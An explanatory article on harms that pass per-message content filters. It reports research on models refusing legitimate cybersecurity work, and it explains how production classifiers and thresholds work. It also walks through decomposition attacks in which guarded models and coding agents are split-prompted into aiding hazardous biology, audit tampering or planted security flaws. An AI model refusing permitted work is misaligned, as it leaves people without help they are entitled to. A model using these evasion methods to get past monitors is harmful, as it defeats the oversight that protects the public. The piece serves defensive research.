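# Harms that pass content filters because each individual output looks benign

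## How AI services screen messages, and which harms that leaves out

Most people use large language models through a hosted service, where a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model on computers it controls and can check both the text users send and the model's answers. Content filters, which are automated systems that score text for signs of harm, do much of this checking. A per-message classifier is a filter that scores one prompt, one output or one exchange (a prompt with its answer) without information about earlier messages or other conversations. It can work well when the harm is in the text itself, as in a request for help with a nerve agent. But some harms, called aggregate harms, exist only in a set of outputs taken together, because of how the outputs combine, how many there are, how often they reach the same person or when they arrive. A per-message classifier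 can pass every output in such a set.

Restaurant reviews are a good example because nothing in them is dangerous. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an eighty-word positive review of a local restaurant. The request may come from a diner who hates writing, or from the owner, who will post the review under an invented name. One false review from an owner is dishonest but does little damage. Now suppose a marketing firm makes 5,000 such requests, varying the dish and the voice, and posts the results for restaurants all over town. Each review still reads no worse than the first, but together they make the ratings unreliable for diners and cause honest restaurants to lose customers to dishonest ones.

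### The layers around a hosted model

Developers start by training the model itself to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which is called refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes results for this layer alone. On OpenAI's biology tests, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. These scores are high, but determined attackers look for the exceptions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current refusal training is not robust enough to stand alone in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's work on its own filters.

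The next layer consists of classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that run during an interaction and block the model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam, Anthropic can instead steer the answer by adding to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a user's text. With its voice models, OpenAI can interrupt a response or play a spoken safety message.

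AI companies back up their classifiers with account enforcement, in which staff and software examine what an account has done and the company may warn, restrict or ban it. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. It investigates in depth only a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm.

This last layer can miss the 5,000 reviews because it usually relies on checks of individual messages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a company trains classifiers to recognize individually harmful interactions, then combines their flags into a figure such as a violation rate for each user. An account that sends 5,000 messages has a violation rate of zero if each message passes.

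### One request through a classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a filter at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the filter in enough detail to follow a request through it. It does the same arithmetic on any text, including the trattoria example.

As the model reads the request, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labeled examples and sums them into one score. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion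 for a small separate classifier. The system keeps a running average of the score so one odd word does not trigger an alarm, and it keeps scoring while the model writes its answer.

Then comes the threshold. Below it, the user simply gets the answer. Above it, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the system mixes the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

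The system refuses a query if the result is high enough. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the team tested this design by scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computing needed.

Newer models have similar safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and a language-model classifier that helps decide whether to block. On most interfaces, flagged requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses activation classifiers that pause the answer partway through while a separate check runs.

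The trattoria request would score near the bottom at the first step and would not reach the next one. The same would be true of each of the other 4,999 requests, because the formula doesn't take earlier requests into account.

Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates on their validation data. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. They weighted ordinary traffic so heavily because real attacks are very rare. For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic says it set a wide "safety margin" and knowingly blocked many requests that were probably benign. Even the question "What is protein?" briefly set off the filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public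 model we’ve ever seen*. No threshold helps much with the reviews, though, because one strict enough to stop the marketing firm's text would also stop the honest diner's.

### Terms for what a monitor examines and how well it does

A monitor can examine a message, a session, a trajectory or an account. Recall, false-positive rate and AUC (area under the curve) measure its accuracy, and the base rate describes the traffic it screens.

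| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One piece of text from the user or the model | "Write eighty words about the trattoria" |
| Session | One continuous conversation or agent run under one account | The firm asks for twenty reviews in one chat, then closes it |
| Trajectory | The ordered record of a session: messages, tool calls and tool results | The request, the draft, the call to a review site, the site's confirmation |
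| Account | The identity under which a service accepts requests | The firm's login, or the key its software uses |
| Recall | The share of harmful cases that a monitor flags | The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 91.4% of short attack prompts |
| False-positive rate | The share of benign cases that a monitor flags | The same probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts |
| AUC | The chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | At 0.9, a fake-review request outscores an honest one in nine random pairs out of ten |
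| Base rate | The share of all traffic that is harmful | 5,000 fake-review requests among 10 million requests: 0.05% |

Many businesses build products on a hosted model and send all their customers' requests through one account, so a single account can represent many people. Anthropic lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, scrambled to protect privacy, but doesn't require it. Without identifiers, a thousand customers of a writing app are hard to tell apart from one very busy customer.

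Recall also depends on what one counts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts an entire attack campaign as caught once the monitor denies any harmful request in it. Other researchers count prompts. If a filter stops only one of the 5,000 reviews, its recall is 0.02% per message but 100% per campaign, even though 4,999 reviews still go out. The base rate also matters, because when it is low, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most flags fall on innocent users.

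### How much text a production classifier reads

Developers have been designing classifiers to consider more of the conversation at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first-generation design, which paired a classifier that read only inputs with one that read only outputs. Cunningham and colleagues later found answers that looked harmless alone but were harmful when read with the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores each answer as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation.

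They then paid outside testers to attack both designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was about half as high, but with counts this small the true size of the gain is uncertain. The wider window made the filter take about 50% more compute to run, so the team then developed the probe, which needs little compute.

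Kramár and colleagues at Google studied filters for catching requests for help with cyberattacks. The filters read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that input can include earlier turns of a conversation and run to about a million tokens. Some of the test conversations opened innocently and became explicitly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these conversations, compared with 8.6% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 13.5% of the conversations and 8.6% of the short prompts. Gradual build-up was therefore harder to catch, even though the filter had the entire conversation and the malice was explicit by the end. The work has since informed the misuse probes that Google runs on the public version of Gemini.

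Some filters read a conversation from its beginning instead of judging each message alone, but they generally cover only one session. Brown and colleagues point out that standard monitors score one agent context at a time, so they cannot detect misuse that shows only across many accounts. (An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Some monitoring covers even less than a session. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on GPT-6 Astra for agents that overstep their instructions, but some requests come through a programming interface without a lasting conversation identifier, and the monitor cannot link those into a single sequence.

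OpenAI has a safeguard, called safety context, that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals what the user intends. For most filters, however, a longer window helps only if the evidence falls within one session. If each of the 5,000 review requests arrives in its own session, a longer window gives the filter no other messages to check.

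### Four ways that acceptable outputs add up to harm

The first is combination, in which different outputs each supply part of something that is harmful only when complete. The reviews, by contrast, are each finished and usable alone. The usual example of combination is a split task, in which a harmful task is divided into requests that each look acceptable. Research papers call this a decomposition attack. In its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user can assemble individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so it assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign.

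When harm comes from the volume of outputs, they can be near copies of each other, as in the case of the 5,000 reviews. Ratings become less reliable as the number of reviews rises, but the harm doesn't begin at any particular review. Sumers and colleagues give an example from computer use, in which a model operates a screen and mouse. A request to click a button on a website may be a routine test of the site or part of a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers with false traffic.

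The restaurant case is invented, but Sumers and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behavior they had seen in actual computer use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Spam and fake reviews are also not among the subjects that get the heaviest protection. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without a cyber element as out of scope for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, though separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope activities.

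Repetition aimed at one person can do harm at much smaller numbers. One negative review of a café is fair comment, but if a former employee posts a new one every day for two months, each in a different voice, the reviews become harassment of the owner. Sixty reviews are a tiny share of a large AI service's traffic, and they do harm because they all have the same target. The person harmed can also be the user. A warm, attentive reply to a lonely person is usually kind, but similar replies every night for a year may feed a dependence that no single reply would create. Under OpenAI's policy, GPT-6 Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age.

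Individually acceptable acts can cause harm when they happen close together, even if their number stays the same. A restaurant's booking page can easily serve 5,000 visitors over a year, but it may go down if 5,000 agents load it in the same minute, even though each visit is ordinary. Similarly, forty false reviews posted in the week before a food guide picks its winners can influence the choice, while forty spread over three years would not. The AI service that wrote the reviews could tell from its records when they were requested, but not when or whether they were posted.

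## Why one message does not carry enough evidence

### Harm in the set and in none of its parts

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of a split task, in which requests q1 to qk can together accomplish a harmful goal h, but no single one can:

q1 ∪ q2 ∪ … ∪ qk ⊨ h, and qi ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish" here. In the tasks they work with, k runs from three to thirteen.

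A harmless puzzle has the same structure. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel with eight suspects and forbids it to reveal the murderer. According to the back cover, the murderer stayed after dinner, is left-handed and reads Latin. A reader asks the chatbot which characters stayed after dinner, which are left-handed and which read Latin. No answer names the murderer, but each rules out half of the remaining suspects, so only one is left after three answers.

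Other readers ask the same questions because they have lost track of a character or have an essay to write. To include this overlap in their experiments, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, assembled 91 harmful tasks that together need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, then collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, about 31 for each. They argue that better classification of the current request cannot determine whether an attacker or an honest user sent it, since both can want exactly the same answer.

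The definition covers only attackers careful enough to make every request look benign. A per-message classifier may well catch someone who lets one openly harmful request slip into the set.

### How far one message can move the odds

The likelihood ratio of a message measures its value as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(message | misuse) / P(message | honest use)

A message's likelihood ratio is how common it is in misuse divided by how common it is in legitimate use. Multiplying the odds of misuse before the message by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1, the message is equally common in both kinds of use and provides no evidence about the sender.

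Suppose the ratio is at most 1.1 for every message a service receives, so misuse produces each message at most 1.1 times as often as honest use does. The same bound holds for the whole set of messages a filter flags, so the filter's recall is at most 1.1 times its false-positive rate. A filter that flags 1% of honest messages catches at most 1.1% of harmful ones, and catching half of the harmful ones means flagging at least 45% of the honest ones. A better classifier can approach this limit, but none can exceed it at any threshold. If the ratio also never falls below 1/1.1, the best possible AUC is about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

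The same inequality appears in differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the inequality applies to any decision rule an observer might use. Privacy engineers keep the ratio close to 1 so that nobody can tell whether a given person is in a dataset. A careful attacker gets the same protection when many honest users ask the same things.

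The low base rate makes matters worse. Say that one account in 100,000 belongs to someone pursuing h, that each of its messages has a ratio of 1.1, and that the messages are independent pieces of evidence. The ratios then multiply:

| Messages from the account | Combined ratio | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.0011% |
| 50 | about 117 | 0.12% |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 12% |
| 121 | about 102,000 | 50% |
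| 150 | about 1.6 million | 94% |

One message raises the probability of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000, too small an increase for a sensible service to act on. After 150 messages, misuse is very likely, even though no message was more suspicious than the first.

The figure of 1.1 is invented, and the real ratio can be much higher for requests that honest users rarely make. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) treats rarity among legitimate users as a weak sign of malice and suggests that the ratio of offensive to defensive use might work better. It also warns that plenty of legitimate work, such as periodic security updates, is rare. Even a ratio of 100 would not be enough in this example, because it raises the probability of misuse only to 0.1%. For one message to justify 99% confidence,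 its ratio would have to be about ten million. Some messages, such as a detailed request for help with a nerve agent, may reach that.

### Why real messages do not simply multiply

The table assumes that the messages are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the sender is honest, one message gives no clue about the next. Under that condition, evidence builds up very fast. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) proves that privacy degrades exponentially as an observer collects conditionally independent observations.

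Real messages are rarely independent, because people stay on a subject. A hospital's security engineer may send 150 questions about intrusions in a week, and after the first few, the rest mostly confirm that this person works in security. A monitor that multiplied all 150 ratios would get a combined ratio of 1.6 million, put the probability of misuse at 94%, and wrongly flag the engineer. If every ten messages provide only as much evidence as one independent message, the 150 messages count as 15, the combined ratio is about 4, and the probability is roughly 4 in 100,000.

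Dependence between messages can also make a set of them stronger evidence than their separate scores suggest. Most honest readers of the detective novel ask only one question. Suppose one in 10,000 honest readers asks all three, while everyone who wants to unmask the murderer does. The set has a ratio of 10,000, whereas multiplying three single ratios of 1.1 gives 1.33. With the same prior of 1 in 100,000, the probability that the reader is after the murderer rises to about 9%. A monitor therefore needs an estimate of how often honest people make the whole combination of requests, which scores for single messages cannot provide. It also has to identify which requests go together, and Sun and colleagues prove that this requirement can defeat even an ideal monitor when attackers use accounts that the service cannot connect.

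### When only the count differs

For harms of volume, the text may provide no evidence at all. The marketing firm from the restaurant example wants each of its 5,000 reviews to read like a diner's. If it succeeds, every request has a ratio of exactly 1, and multiplying 5,000 of these ratios still gives 1, so reading more of the firm's requests in this way never raises suspicion.

The number of requests an account makes can be much stronger evidence than any single request. Suppose that one honest account in a million asks for more than 500 reviews in a month, and that half of the accounts run by fake-review firms do. Passing 500 then has a likelihood ratio of 500,000. If one account in 100,000 belongs to such a firm, an account that passes 500 has about an 83% chance of belonging to one, and the service can work that out without reading a review. The same count is much weaker evidence against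 an account that many customers share, such as a writing app's.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which is a common and often legitimate technique. The report includes an approximation of a recurring prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic wrote that such a prompt "may seem benign on its own". It recognized the pattern when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The wording helped reveal the pattern because the prompts resembled one another, and a filter that scores one prompt at a time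 cannot measure that resemblance.

### Measuring what the answers give away together

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user can infer from a service's answers, rather than what the service can infer about the user. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force a model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants forbidden knowledge and can piece it together from permitted outputs, so it can partly succeed.

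They measure that degree as impermissible information leakage, which compares the attacker's belief in the correct forbidden answer before and after the conversation:

leakage = belief after × log(belief after / belief before)

In the detective novel, the reader starts with a belief of 1/8 in the true murderer. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is 0.25 bits after the first answer, 1 bit after the second and 3 bits after the third. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final belief because an attacker who is nearly certain is more dangerous than one who is still mostly guessing.

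In one test, a small model assigned a 10% probability to the correct answer to a hazardous biology question. After a larger, filtered model answered three related questions, that probability rose to 98.5%. A check for forbidden outputs would have found no failure, because the larger model never gave the forbidden answer.

The proposed defense, information censorship, caps the expected leakage. The cap must hold for every attacker the provider wants to guard against, including ones who already know a lot. For example, an answer that halves the list of suspects leaks 0.25 bits to a reader who starts with eight, but 1 bit to a reader who has already narrowed the list to two.

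Glukhov and colleagues also consider an attacker who opens a new conversation for every question. They prove that the total leakage over k answers is at most k times the cap for one answer, plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. In that case, a provider that wants to keep the total within 1 bit would have to limit each answer to 0.01 bits for 100 questions, or 0.001 bits for 1,000.

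With a cap of 0.01 bits, the chatbot could no longer say who stayed after dinner. The filter limits what an answer contains no matter who receives it, so the chatbot would also have to refuse a student writing an essay, or add random errors to the answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user can learn a lot only if the useful knowledge is not tied to the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer would make an attacker more confident of something permissible. For example, the chatbot can freely give the novel's year of publication, but it cannot be very useful about the plot.

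They compare the problem with the history of data privacy. Early methods removed names from datasets, but researchers still identified people by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy replaced those methods with a limit on what any release can reveal, which makes the data noisier. The comparison is good, but a database has a defined set of records to protect, whereas Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list all harmful goals in advance. A provider would also have to estimate what attackers already believe. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the trade-off exists than for deciding where to set the cap.

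### Would stricter refusal or a smarter model be enough?

Models could refuse more requests, and better models might learn to recognize what a user is after. Reading intent from a single request does catch some people. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy under which a model declines whenever a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. This stops users who are careless or angry enough to announce their plans.

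Judging intent from a single message depends on what the user chooses to disclose. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an older OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for the same actions, purely because the introductions differed. They conclude that intent cannot be reliably deduced from the request alone, and that judging single prompts is necessary but not sufficient.

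Better models could make fewer mistakes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with each ambiguous request worded five ways. On average, the models answered safely in all five wordings for only 53% of the ambiguous requests. For 25%, the safety of the answer changed with the wording, and for 21%, all five answers were unsafe. Some of these mistakes are clearly fixable. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely, it often identified them as calling for caution.

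But these errors involve risks that are visible in a single request. Sun and colleagues include a task in their collection only if each of its requests should be allowed when seen alone. A model that correctly judged each request on its own would therefore allow all of them.

The case for stricter refusal is stronger than the likelihood ratio suggests, because an attacker needs every piece of the task. If a service refused 10% of requests at random, a seven-piece task would lose at least one piece 52% of the time, but the service would also refuse one honest request in ten. Sun and colleagues cap refusals of honest requests for the same functionality at 1%. At that rate, random refusal would stop only about 7% of seven-piece tasks, and fewer if refused users can try again.

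Models already refuse many legitimate requests from people in sensitive fields. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All of the prompts were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive and watered-down answers. The rate was 34.3% for prompts about analyzing malware and 43.8% for prompts about hardening systems against attack. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them.

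The three models refused students who said they were authorized more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. An attacker can make the same claim, so an unverified claim is poor evidence of whether the user is authorized. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may treat these students better, but they still could not verify the claim from the message alone.

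OpenAI's alternative is to focus more on the answer than on the user's intent. In safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5, the reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows. Most high-risk biology questions could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and refusing them all would block a lot of legitimate study. When GPT-5's reasoning version gave unsafe answers to biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of those answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

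In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, less detailed answers should leak less information, but they also withhold detail from researchers who need it. General answers are not reliably safe, either. Uppaal and colleagues' automated grader rated 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. OpenAI's reward scores each answer against its own prompt, so two answers that are harmful only in combination can both receive full marks for safety.

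## Experiments on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

Much of the experimental work on split tasks goes back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which considers attackers who use more than one model. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. An attacker can send the difficult parts to a strong, guarded model that refuses requests that look harmful, and the harmful parts to a weak, unguarded model that accepts almost anything but often makes mistakes.

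In the detective-novel example, the publisher's chatbot is the guarded model. The weak model could be a small one on the reader's laptop, which doesn't refuse to name a murderer but has no access to the book. The reader pastes the chatbot's clues into the small model and asks who did it.

For the unguarded model in the pair, attackers can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed models.

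### Two models against one

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues asked for programs that work but contain a deliberate security flaw. They tested 300 cases, pairing each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded in none of them because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 2.0%. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7%.

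To test whether working in steps helps a model without a second model, the researchers had each model do all the steps itself. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3%, Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero, and Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, fell from 24.3% to 17.0%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from adding the second model.

The gain depended heavily on the weak model. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B's rate doubled to 49.7%, but Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will grow as either model improves. Their results mostly fit this, although Llama 2 7B did better with help (10.0%) than the larger 13B version (4.0%).

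Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming problems and GPT-4 judged the answers, so the exact rates may be unreliable. In another experiment, the researchers combined two image generators to make nude images in unrealistic settings, then labeled the results by hand without knowing which method had produced each one. The combination succeeded 30% of the time, while neither generator alone succeeded more than 2% of the time. The researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the guarded models, so these experiments don't show whether splitting the task is an attacker's best option.

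### Misuse uplift on biology questions

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared splitting with jailbreaks directly. They also found a problem with the earlier hacking tasks: newer guarded models did not refuse the published examples, so an attacker could simply have asked. Their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), measures misuse uplift, which is the difference between two success rates:

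misuse uplift = success rate with the guarded model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

If a weak model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly on its own and 45 with help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If it already answers 90 correctly, help can add at most 10 points. A test of uplift therefore needs questions that weak models get wrong, that guarded models refuse, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse.

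Such questions are hard to find. GPT-4.1 produced 4,800 candidates by rewriting questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. The first filter kept the 4,042 on which several strong models willing to answer them agreed. The second kept the 1,227 of these that safety-trained Claude Sonnet models refused. The last kept only questions that two weaker open-weight models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 in biology. An appendix counts 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but on either count about 1% or less survived. The "correct" answers are the ones the strong models agreed on, and no expert set the answer key.

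The researchers then tried several attacks on these 50 questions, making up to twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The ranges in the last column cover a basic and an improved version of the split-task attack.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3–50.6 |
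| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6–46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8–65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0–68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3–82.0 |

Splitting made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks well. The best jailbreak worked about as well as splitting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker therefore gains most from splitting when the guarded model refuses direct requests and resists jailbreaks.

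GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to around 50% overstates the uplift, though. Guessing gets about 25% right because each question has four options, and GPT-5 scored far below that when asked directly because it refused almost every question. The weak model in this attack, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to guessing on its own, so GPT-5's help added roughly 20 to 26 points, which is still a lot given how often it refuses the original questions.

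The guarded models also refused many of the fragments, so these did not pass as harmless requests. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the fragments and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Refusal training blocked much of the attack, but the answers that got through were enough to raise the score.

Splitting made results worse on the original WMDP questions, which guarded models answer freely. This makes sense because a model that gets the whole question can use all the context, while splitting leaves the weak model to assemble the answer from fragments. The result also shows that the benefit on BSD comes from getting help that the guarded model would otherwise refuse, rather than from giving the models more time to think.

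Multiple-choice questions are a limited stand-in for real misuse. An attacker can answer one by ruling out three options, but a person trying to make something work in a laboratory has no list of options to choose from. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended chemical-weapons tasks and checked its scoring against experts. It found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from a guarded model could close about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted stronger one.

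### How well a classifier separates the fragments

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured how well a per-message classifier could recognize the fragments. They used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, to separate prompts derived from BSD questions from prompts derived from ordinary WMDP questions. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split tasks, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

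Next, they trained the filter on a fifth of the prompts from the attacks it would face. The AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for split tasks. Real services rarely know an attack this well in advance, so 0.76 is an optimistic estimate.

It is still well above 0.52, the upper limit in the earlier example of messages that are almost equally common in misuse and honest use, so these fragments did contain clues. Some of the clues may come from clumsy writing by Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that produced the fragments, or from differences in topic between the two question sets. In one respect, though, the comparison is harder than ordinary filtering, because even the permitted prompts concern hazardous biology. The same researchers got better results from a monitor that stores each account's most suspicious prompts.

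### Agents that carry out the parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents' actions rather than answers. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and staff chat. Nearly half involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chart of steps and their dependencies. Software filled in specific actions, GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, and the researchers checked every task.

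GPT-4o then divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check whether the subtasks looked harmless, the team ran all 1,522 through three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models had no access to the original task or the neighboring subtasks. On average, they labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. One person also labeled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 94.7% to 98.7% of them. People also checked the splits in DecomposedHarm, the dataset from which Pramod and colleagues built their split-task examples.

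These rates are high for single requests, but an attack needs about six requests. If 3% of subtasks are flagged independently, about one task in six contains at least one flagged subtask. A service that investigated every flag might therefore catch some of the attacks, but it would also investigate many honest users.

Seven agents attempted every task in two forms. In the whole version, the agent received the harmful task as one request. In the split version, it received the subtasks one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each, so the agent could build on earlier work only through the files and records it had changed. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every condition for success. Fixed rules checked about three-quarters of the conditions, and GPT-4o judged the rest in whole or in part. If an agent refused any subtask, the task counted as refused.

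| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, split (%) | Completed, whole (%) | Completed, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

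Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but at most one in six when the tasks were split. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. They refused more often, but refusals account for only 32% and 26% of their failures, respectively. In the other failures, they attempted the task but made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Those mistakes are poor protection because better agents will probably make fewer of them.

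DecompBench does not measure misuse uplift as BSD does. To show that the tasks are difficult, it tested a small Llama model with its refusals removed on the whole versions, and the model completed none. But it did not test that model on the split versions, which consist of simpler steps. An unguarded model might manage some of those without a guarded model's help.

In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether an insider who writes work orders for a coding agent could get it to introduce a security flaw. They divided each of 199 changes that would introduce a flaw into three routine orders and gave these to nine agents in separate sessions. To check the outcome without an AI judge, they ran a program that tried to exploit the finished software. The exploit worked in 53% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, and the agents refused only twice in all of these runs. When four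 of the agents received the same changes as single direct requests, they produced the flaw in 0% to 20% of cases. The Claude agents mostly refused, while OpenAI's agents mostly wrote a secure version instead.

The agents might have lacked the earlier orders when they worked on the last one, so Steinberg and Gal tested giving all three in one continuous session. The success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT-5.3, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4, and hardly at all for the Gemini and Kimi agents. They estimate that missing memory explains about half of the gap between split and direct requests, but their figures for individual agents suggest less, about a third for GPT-5.3 and a fifth for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents that had the whole history did not necessarily recognize what the orders would accomplish together.

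AI code reviewers rejected most of the flawed software when they examined the combined change, approving an average of 24.8%. Their only job was to look for problems, whereas the coding agents were trying to finish the work.

### Partial refusals and larger models

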